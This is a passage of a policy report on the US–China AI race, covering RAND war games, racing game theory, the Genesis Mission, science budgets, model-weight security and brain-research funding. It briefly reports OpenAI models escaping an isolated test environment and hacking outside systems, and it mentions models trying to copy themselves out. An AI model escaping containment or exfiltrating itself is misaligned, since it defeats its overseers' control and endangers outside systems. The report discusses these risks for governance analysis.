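Exercises are good for exposing missing preparations. If former deputy secretaries and serving officials can't say who would disconnect a power station from an infected network, there is a fair chance that no one has worked it out. Someone who wasn't at the exercise may have a plan, but a government can check that quickly.

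RAND's exercises are weak evidence of what a real president would do. Participants don't risk lives or their careers, and the president they advise never responds. They have two hours, and in the Robot Insurgency exercise an expert eventually tells them who the attacker was, which real officials might never learn. Many participants have never held the jobs they are playing. Of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. One session had nine junior analysts and one official among its 12 participants. RAND invited people partly because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they probably took the subject more seriously than an average cabinet would.

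The link between beliefs and recommendations also has two possible explanations. Belief in a first-mover advantage may lead people to favour aggressive action, or people who already favour a hard line against China may be more inclined to believe in the advantage. RAND could test these explanations by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings about the advantage and comparing their recommendations. Six runs would have been too few to learn much from this comparison, but hundreds might be enough.

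Designers can also build a lesson into a game without meaning to. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of another game, Intelligence Rising, held over four years. They found that races between AI developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These findings reflect what the facilitators saw players experience, but the designers had chosen the dangers the players faced.

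### The argument for getting there first

Exercises can show that officials' choices depend on the first-mover advantage, but not whether the advantage exists. The case for racing has five premises:

1. Human-level AI will arrive as a distinct event, so one state will have it before the others.
2. That state will quickly turn it into decisive power.
3. Its rivals will be unable to catch up.
4. The United States can improve its chance of being first by speeding up.
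5. Coming second to China would be worse than the accidents and conflicts that haste may cause.

Definitions of human-level AI differ, so it may be hard to say when anyone has reached it. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Jeffrey Ding compares the competition to a marathon in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies, and no single invention marks the finish line. This argument is strong if progress stays gradual but much weaker if AI begins to automate AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a large gap in ability.

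In a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the idea that AI could give a state decisive power. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by far richer countries. To overcome such a deterrent, a state with AI would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead. No one could test the strike beforehand, and thousands of things would have to go right. Even an attack with just 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle weapons into the attacker's territory.

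Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions by organisations that disagree. The argument is persuasive about conquest, but it applies less to a state that uses AI to dominate world markets or subvert its rivals' politics. Fearon regards mass subversion and the spread of weapons to small groups as the greater dangers.

A lead may not last either. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and others can rediscover its methods. An article in Lawfare points out that China is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States and can partly make up for inferior chips by using more of them. Whether this is enough to catch up depends on how quickly the leader improves, so participants in Two Moonshots wanted a way to assess how long an advantage would last.

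Speeding up helps the United States only if China doesn't respond in kind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to analyse two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risks. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the winner gains 10 and the loser 4. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one hurries, it wins. A system built in haste takes 2 from both countries because of the added danger. Each country can therefore expect 7 if both keep the normal pace, but a country that hurries alone gets 8 and leaves its rival with 2. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry, and each can then expect only 5 with the same even chance of winning.

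If the danger lowers payoffs by 5 instead of 2, a country that hurries alone gets 5, less than the 7 it could expect if both were patient. An agreement to go slowly can then hold if each side trusts the other. A country that expects its rival to hurry will still hurry too, because it would get 2 that way and −1 by waiting. In this example, restraint becomes possible once the danger lowers payoffs by more than 3, half the difference between first and second prize. Officials who accept the first-mover advantage can therefore still favour an agreement if they think the danger is large enough. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about the prize and the danger, and participants in Two Moonshots couldn't agree on them even in the same room.

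Experts disagree most sharply over the premise that losing to China is the worse outcome. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, calls for several parallel "moonshot" programmes to secure a leading role for the United States. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, thinks competition already leads companies to neglect safety and that the consequences will grow as the systems become more capable. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh, who has worked with the AI Futures Project, describes four ways a race might end: the United States could impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems it can't fully trust, provoke China into escalating, or negotiate later with less ability to verify a deal. Marsh considers all four worse than negotiating early.

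Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection, gives a reason to prefer speed regardless of who wins. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before human-level AI, when states are guessing at one another's progress, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Openness would be difficult because competitors have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

The argument for racing is weak because it needs all five premises and each is doubtful. Someone who gave each premise an independent 70% chance of being true would put the chance that all five are true at only about 17%. But governments can act on false beliefs. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. Washington therefore has to plan for what Beijing believes as well as what is true.

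### Preparing without winning or stopping the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND propose a strategy for this situation that borrows from the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow AI down. There would then be less to gain from an attack and less to fear from a rival's breakthrough.

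Such measures reduce *D*, the loss from early arrival in the earlier formula, and do little to hasten that arrival, so they can be worthwhile even when early arrival is unlikely. The strategy has two weaknesses. A resilient country may still lose if the first-mover advantage is overwhelming, and Beijing may be unable to tell a system for countering AI-enabled forces from an AI-enabled force.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can also make a country more competitive. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are putting unpredictable agents into complicated systems that already fail in ways nobody foresees. Competitiveness then depends on the benefit that remains after the damage. If one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, and another gains the same but starts two years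 later and loses only 10, the second catches up six years after the first started and then stays ahead. Jackson's reasoning applies to futures between abundance and catastrophe, and it would not hold if the leader could disable its rivals in the first two years.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the federal government develop three capacities. One is situational awareness, or knowing what new AI systems can do. CNAS would give this task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, along with more money and a lead role across agencies. CNAS would also protect whistleblowers at AI companies and prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

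Policy agility means being able to change the rules quickly. A standing group under the White House would write contingency plans and report regularly to Congress. Preparing plans this way is a better response to a short deadline than bypassing procedure, because lawyers and legislators can examine emergency measures before an emergency.

CNAS wants agencies and companies to update their emergency plans together, hold regular exercises and review what went wrong after each incident. In July 2026, eight months after the CNAS report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked outside systems. CNAS describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

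### Canada's scenario workshop

Canada approached the subject through a range of possible futures. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, they considered five versions of 2030:

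| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Hardly more capable than now, but easier to control | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced but below human level, with society vulnerable | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
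| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under one actor's control | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Cooperate to prevent its development |

The organisers chose these futures to highlight neglected risks and did not present them as equally likely. RAND puts participants in one crisis and makes them choose how to respond, which reveals what they don't know and where they disagree. The Canadian method makes it easier to see which policies suit several futures, but doesn't require participants to decide anything during the exercise.

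The two also led to different advice. RAND's participants split over whether to race, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that no one build human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The choice of scenarios partly explains the difference, since three of the five involve superintelligence and call for cooperation. Canada's position probably matters too, because Canadian officials can expect to live with the result of a race between the United States and China whoever wins, while American officials can imagine winning it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore want other governments to start drafting agreements now, even if the United States and China refuse to take part, so that both can join later.

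## The proposed American Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended almost the opposite of what Cass-Beggs and da Mota would later propose. Its annual report came out on 19 November 2024, four months before the Ottawa workshop. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

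The commission wanted a system that would be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This goal is closer to superintelligence than to a machine that can do most office work.

According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission wanted Congress to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. It also wanted the Pentagon to treat the project as a national priority. Despite the project's name, the commission did not ask for a secret government laboratory. It gave no specific investment plan, and critics also complained that it had little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

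### What the government did instead

Congress did not create the programme, and the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 did not propose a government project to build AGI. Most of the plan's more than 90 measures were meant to help private companies build and sell AI faster. It also called for research into how to understand and control AI systems, and for agencies to help companies guard their work against spies and insiders.

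On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, the closest thing to a national project. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to use AI in science. The Department of Energy leads it because it has 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest computers and large collections of scientific data. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is the mission's director.

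The order directed the department to build a "closed-loop" experimentation platform, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI model trained on past experiments predicts which new material might have a useful property. A robotic laboratory then makes the material, measures it and feeds the result back into the model to improve its next prediction. People can run this cycle by hand, but robots can repeat it day and night. The department calls the whole system the American Science and Security Platform. It extends a plan for scientific datasets in the AI Action Plan, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) explained when the mission began.

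Competition with China was one reason for the mission's launch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Genesis Mission* that China is keeping pace with the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in scientific publications, research facilities and the training of scientists. The mission is therefore a competitiveness policy, but it focuses more on science and engineering than on building human-level AI.

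The Genesis Mission also has a military side. In July 2026 the White House described 18 challenges for the mission in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). They include designing parts for nuclear weapons and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. Others include childhood cancer, cheaper electricity and the analysis of 150 petabytes of data from space. None of the 18 concerns how to keep advanced AI under control.

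### Budget, partners and results

The mission has no single budget, and its headline figures combine different kinds of funding. The "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced in July 2026 covers commitments from over 15 agencies. The Pentagon is contributing a large part of it, with more than $200 million from the 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later, according to AIP's account of the mission's July summit.

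The Department of Energy's own awards are smaller. In December 2025 it announced $320 million, mostly for its national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July 2026 it committed more than $250 million to a first round of open competition. In October it added $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). If none of these awards overlap, they total about $825 million, some of it spread over several years.

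Companies contribute mainly in kind. Two dozen organisations signed agreements in the first weeks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). By July 2026 partners had promised more than $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and cash (Department of Energy, 2026). Google's share was $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Suppliers usually value such contributions at list price, so they may cost the companies much less than the stated amounts.

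The open competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, from which the Department of Energy chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to design, build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. After selecting the projects, the department still had to negotiate the awards, and it kept the right to cancel any of them.

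For the mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reported 297 projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer, Lux, which came online in less than a year. These are all inputs, so they don't show that the mission is working. It would be unfair to expect discoveries yet, because most of the projects had been running for a few months at most.

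Its goal will be hard to check later too. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. The White House has also spoken of doubling research *output*, which a country can do by hiring twice as many scientists. Doubling productivity requires each scientist or dollar to achieve twice as much. Counting papers would not show whether that had happened, since AI makes papers easier to write.

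### Cuts to other research

While promoting Genesis, the administration asked Congress to cut most of the science budget. For 2026, it requested 55% less for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields. Congress cut the agency's $9.06 billion budget by only 3.4%, Mervis (2026) reports in *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*.

The administration tried again to cut research funding for 2027. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) lists proposed cuts of 54.7% to the NSF, 12.8% to the National Institutes of Health and 15% to the Energy Department's Office of Science. The NSF cut would be about $4.8 billion in one year, nearly as much as all federal commitments to Genesis. The Office of Science would lose more than $1.2 billion, well over what the department awarded through Genesis in the mission's first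 year.

These cuts may not happen. Senate appropriators have proposed small increases for the NSF and for NASA's science programmes, while House appropriators back cuts of 20% to the NSF and 17% to NASA science, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). The deadline for a decision is 11 December 2026, ten weeks after the budget year began. Even if the Senate prevails, universities will have spent most of the year not knowing whether they could pay new researchers.

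In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview with Zhang (2026), Gil denies reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis. He has also asked Congress for more research money and for a law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Unless Congress passes that law, a later president could end the mission unilaterally.

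Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, accepts that Genesis has a place among federal research programmes but says it cannot replace the other agencies. Ramzanali served in a Democratic administration, but his point is sound, because AI models for biology learn from the results of experiments, which need funding.

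The White House has also proposed a rule that would give political appointees control over research grants and restrict work with foreign scientists. It drew nearly 500,000 public comments, according to *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026).

### Visas for researchers

On 19 September 2025 Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners. Employers previously paid $2,000 to $5,000. Stanford, Michigan and Columbia universities each employed more than 200 people on these visas that year, according to the news site Higher Ed Dive. A university that hired 50 researchers from abroad would pay $5 million under the new fee, up from at most $250,000.

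A federal judge in Washington upheld the H-1B visa fee in December 2025, and another in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, according to AIP's history of the dispute. In August the administration proposed a new rule with a fee of about $103,000. It wants companies to hire more Americans, but an economist at the Wharton business school warned that they might move the jobs abroad (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*). In September the administration also renewed the fee that the court had struck down (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

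The supply of foreign students is also shrinking. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026) projects that the government issued 29% fewer student visas in 2025 than in 2024. The administration has since announced plans to limit how long students may stay and floated a $100,000 charge for working in the country after graduation, according to Times Higher Education's *US ‘no longer place students want to go’ after latest visa rules* (2026).

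The United States can bring in foreign experts on visas within months, while students on Genesis's new graduate fellowships will need about five years to finish a doctorate. If human-level AI comes by 2028, almost none of those students will have graduated, and the visa policy will already have kept experts out. If it comes in 2050, the country will have had time to train replacements, but it will have lost the work those experts would have done in the meantime.

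### How big a Manhattan Project would be today

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each peaked at annual spending of about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project cost about $940 million in 1944, when GDP was $224 billion, and Apollo cost about $3 billion in 1966, when GDP was about $815 billion. GDP is now around $32 trillion, so the same share would be about $128 billion.

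In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of about $740 billion.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year (1944) | $0.94 billion | 0.42% |
| Apollo, peak year (1966) | $3 billion | 0.37% |
| The same effort in 2026 | $128 billion | 0.4% |
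| Four companies' planned capital spending in 2026 | $740 billion | 2.3% |
| Federal commitments to Genesis, more than one year | $5 billion | Under 0.02% |

The four companies will spend nearly six times as much in 2026 as a new Manhattan Project would in its peak year. They spend as much as the whole federal commitment to Genesis every two and a half days. These comparisons slightly overstate their effort, because they build some of their data centres abroad and use many of them to serve customers. But even if only a fifth of the money went towards more capable AI, that share would exceed $128 billion.

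A government that spent $128 billion on data centres would add about 17% to what the four companies are already spending. It would also compete for the same chips, electricians and power connections, so part of its spending would raise prices or take equipment from the companies it wanted to help. In the 1940s no private firm was building an atomic bomb, so the project depended on federal money. In the 1980s DARPA's $1 billion Strategic Computing Initiative could still shift its field. To make much difference today, a public programme has to pay for things that companies won't buy for themselves.

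Some of those things are cheap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), the think tank's advice to the government before the plan appeared, estimates that preparing the Energy Department's physics and chemistry data for training AI would cost about $100 million. Robotic laboratories would cost $20 million to $40 million. Genesis is a sensible answer to the problem that firms have little reason to pay for data their competitors could also use, or for research into rare childhood cancers, where few patients would buy a drug.

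The foundation also wanted a 24-hour operations centre to follow the most capable models and assess their risks. Research into controlling AI also suits public funding, because a company that pays for it shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. Genesis could support this research with the same laboratories and supercomputers.

### Protecting the weights

Government may be able to contribute most on security. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the model without the owner noticing.

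RAND has defined five levels of security for AI model weights. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fourth and fifth levels are for defending against states. No company had reached the third level, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That judgement is two years old, but the top levels are still hard to reach. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

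One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. A data centre limited to 100 kilobytes a second could still send out about 17 answers of 1,000 words every second, but a thief using the whole connection would need 116 days to send out a terabyte. That limit would be too low to serve millions of customers. A laboratory can therefore protect a model well while only its own staff use it, but has to accept more risk when it starts to sell access.

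Other defences include keeping fewer copies of a model, limiting who has access to them and vetting those staff. Intelligence agencies can help by warning companies which foreign services are targeting them and by testing the companies' defences with the methods those services use. The same measures give some protection against a model that tries to copy itself out, a danger that Hastings-Woodhouse says can arise before training has finished.

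Securing a model's weights does not protect the methods used to train it. An engineer can memorize a new training method and take it to a rival, which can then build its own model if it has enough compute. The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and an isolated site at Los Alamos, but Soviet spies still got the design of the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety research.

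### One project or several

Some people would go further than the commission and have the government bring all work on the most capable models into a single project, partly to protect it better from theft. Suppose four companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their model weights to a foreign state in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A single project with the same defences would have a 20% chance. Spies would concentrate on it, though, and merging the companies' work would make theft more likely if the extra attention pushed the project's risk above 59%.

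A single project would also be easier to oversee, since inspectors would have one site to watch and one set of managers to question. It would end the race between American companies, and so remove the commercial pressure to cut tests short. But the project would still have foreign rivals, and its managers could cite competition with China to justify cutting tests short.

The most serious objection to the project is how China would react. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Beijing would have even less reason to trust a project whose declared aim was to reach AGI first. It might start its own project, as in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario,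 or try to sabotage the American one. Private companies racing for profit may also alarm Beijing, but their race is not a declared national plan to overtake China.

Centralisation would also put a very powerful technology under whoever controls the project. If AI can replace many of the officials, soldiers and analysts whose cooperation a president needs, a president or a few managers could take over at the same single point where the project is overseen. Competing companies are an imperfect check on that, but they give courts, Congress and the public more than one source of information. Secrecy would weaken the check further. Another study in Hatz's review finds that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust it needs for cooperation.

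The legal basis is weak. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, might let the president direct so much of the chip supply to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. But lawyers dispute whether that would work without Congress or the courts.

The government also lacks the engineers to run such a project. Most of the people who can train these models work for the companies, often for far more than a federal salary, and some would resign if the government took over the companies' laboratories. Genesis already depends on partners for much of its AI software and computing. The government is better prepared to protect such a project than to run it, because the national laboratories have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

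On balance, the case against a single project is stronger. The federal government can pay for better security and demand inspections at several companies without merging them. Only ending the race between them requires a merger, and a faster race with China could cancel that gain. A project that needed a new law, new sites and thousands of staff could also easily take two years to get going, by which time human-level AI may have arrived. The balance would change if companies proved unable to protect their model weights from foreign states even with government help, or if one company lost control of a dangerous system and the others refused to slow down.

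### Making a single project safer

A president might centralise anyway, perhaps in a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether that would be wise and asks how to limit the danger if it happens. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, remain free to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. Hastings-Woodhouse then proposes seven safety features:

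1. Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the leadership quickly, and can dissent without risking their jobs.
2. Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and no new stage begins until the team has made a case that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or blocks the training of new models.
4. Internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
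5. A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for theft, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.
6. Engineers develop ways to verify an international agreement, for example with controls built into chips.
7. The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research themselves.

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. At the time of the proposal, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would therefore test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

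Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC for urgent warnings. American agencies have used this system since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Fast reporting helps only if the project's leaders are willing to act on it. A project meant to beat China will tend to attract leaders who believe in the race, and they will find reasons to keep going when a test result is ambiguous. The board is the best protection against this because Congress would give it the power to say no. It is also the feature most likely to be missing if a president sets up the project in a hurry.

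### An alliance instead of a national project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models with AI companies in a public-private partnership. The partners would start with a pilot project, increase the investment if it went well, and gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at a few heavily protected sites. Finally, the allies would seek agreements with their adversaries. Members would get access to the most advanced chips, which would give countries and companies a reason to join.

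Belfield expects such a project to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or company. No president could redirect it alone if the allies had real votes, and allied governments would have less reason to fear being left behind. China might see it as little better than a purely American project, since China would face a larger coalition that also controlled the supply of chips. Belfield puts an agreement with adversaries last in the sequence, when the allies would have the least need to offer concessions.

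The proposal also assumed that almost no company could afford the largest training runs. Belfield calculated that by 2030 the largest might need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Four American companies now spend on that scale every year, so they need public partners less and would lose more by sharing control. Belfield allowed years or decades for building the partnership and the international rules around it. That may be soon enough if human-level AI arrives in 2050, but if it arrives earlier, the allies would have to begin with something much smaller, such as shared security standards for the companies' existing data centres.

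## Public funding of brain and cognitive science in Europe, the United States and China

American AI companies have put most of their money into one method, training very large neural networks on huge amounts of text, images and code. Governments have long funded research on the human brain, the only proven example of human-level intelligence.

Cognitive science combines psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy to study how people think. Nobody can watch a thought, so cognitive scientists infer it from behaviour. In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the time they took to answer, which suggested that people search their memory one item at a time. Neuroscience studies the brain itself, from single cells to whole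 regions. The two fields overlap, but the largest government programmes have mostly paid for neuroscience.

A government that expects human-level AI might fund brain and cognitive science for three reasons. The research might open another route to such AI, since the brain runs on 15 to 20 watts, far less than current AI systems use (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025). It could supply methods for testing AI systems and working out how they reach their answers. It could also show how AI will affect people, for instance whether children who study with it learn more or less.

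### Europe's Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of two long-term research programmes to help European industry. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would reconstruct and simulate a human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The EU and its partners promised €1 billion and paid €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

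In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the cognitive neuroscience from the Human Brain Project, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter to the European Commission complaining of poor management and scientific drift. An independent committee recommended restoring the research, and in February 2015 the project's directors replaced the three-person committee with a larger board. Markram blames the dispute on money and neuroscientists who would not unite behind one vision. But the cut was also a scientific mistake, because a perfect copy of a brain would be as hard to understand as the original, and cognitive neuroscience tries to connect the activity of cells with thought.

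The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole brain. One of its detailed maps, of a region of the hippocampus that is important for memory, contains about 5 million neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. The project's researchers produced an atlas of about 200 brain structures, identified six new regions in the prefrontal cortex, and built computer models of individual patients' brains. They also began a trial with 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether such models make epilepsy surgery more successful. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies.

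The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the project with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience and with advances in neuromorphic computing, which uses chips that imitate nerve cells. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls this assessment strongly positive. The experts behind it were independent, but the Commission funded the project and EBRAINS is the research platform that grew out of it. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part in the project, was less impressed, saying "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

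Both judgements can be right, because the project built useful tools but missed its main goal. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubts that it would have won funding without a ridiculously ambitious goal. DARPA's managers had made similar promises to Congress 30 years earlier. The project has so far contributed little towards human-level AI, since none of the main methods behind today's leading language models came from it.

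### The US BRAIN Initiative

The American programme, which also began in 2013, had a more modest aim. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays researchers to develop tools for recording and altering brain activity, which other scientists can use to study any disease. The programme's 2025 roadmap covers shared data, treatments that target particular brain circuits, research on human volunteers and patients, and "NeuroAI", which uses findings about the brain to design AI and uses AI to study the brain.

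Congress funds the NIH BRAIN Initiative through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and, until 2026, through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set extra payments years in advance. The figures come from the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from two reports on that year's spending law, the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*.

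| Budget year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | about $235 million | $195 million | about $430 million |

In 2023 the Cures Act payment rose sharply, and Congress cut the regular budget by half. Congress didn't restore that money when the Cures Act payments shrank, so total funding fell by more than half in two years. The payment timetable wasn't based on how promising the research was or how soon human-level AI might arrive.

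The initiative now faces another drop in funding. The House bill for 2027 contains no Cures Act money, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*. If the regular budget stays flat, the total will fall to about a third of its 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million to fill the gap. House appropriators have rejected President Trump's proposed cuts of about 7% to the NIH institutes for neurological disorders and mental health, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Congress was still negotiating in late autumn, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight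 in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Even a steady budget may pay for fewer new projects, because NIH now funds several years of some grants up front. A four-year grant of $500,000 a year then takes $2 million from the first year's budget, enough to have started four such grants when NIH paid for them one year at a time.

US federal funding for cognitive science is in more danger than funding for neuroscience. The National Science Foundation's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences normally funds more than 60% of American social and psychological research, including cognitive neuroscience. In August 2026 the foundation announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities, none of them for the directorate, according to The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026). The foundation wants to close the directorate and keep only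 the grants that suit the administration's priorities. The directorate has not replaced departing programme officers, the staff who run its grants, so it could decline even if Congress keeps it open.

### China's brain projects and the Beijing institute

The China Brain Project started in September 2021, after six years of preparation. Lu's *China Brain Project* describes the project's design as "one body two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are brain-inspired AI and the treatment of brain disorders. The first phase has 59 projects and a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan (roughly $450 million).

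Chinese planners have openly said they want brain research to lead to general AI. The government's 2017 AI plan named general AI as a key to a first-mover advantage and brain-inspired research as one way to reach it, according to *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, by CSET analysts Hannas and Chang (2021), describes a state-backed effort to achieve breakthroughs in AI by modelling human cognition.

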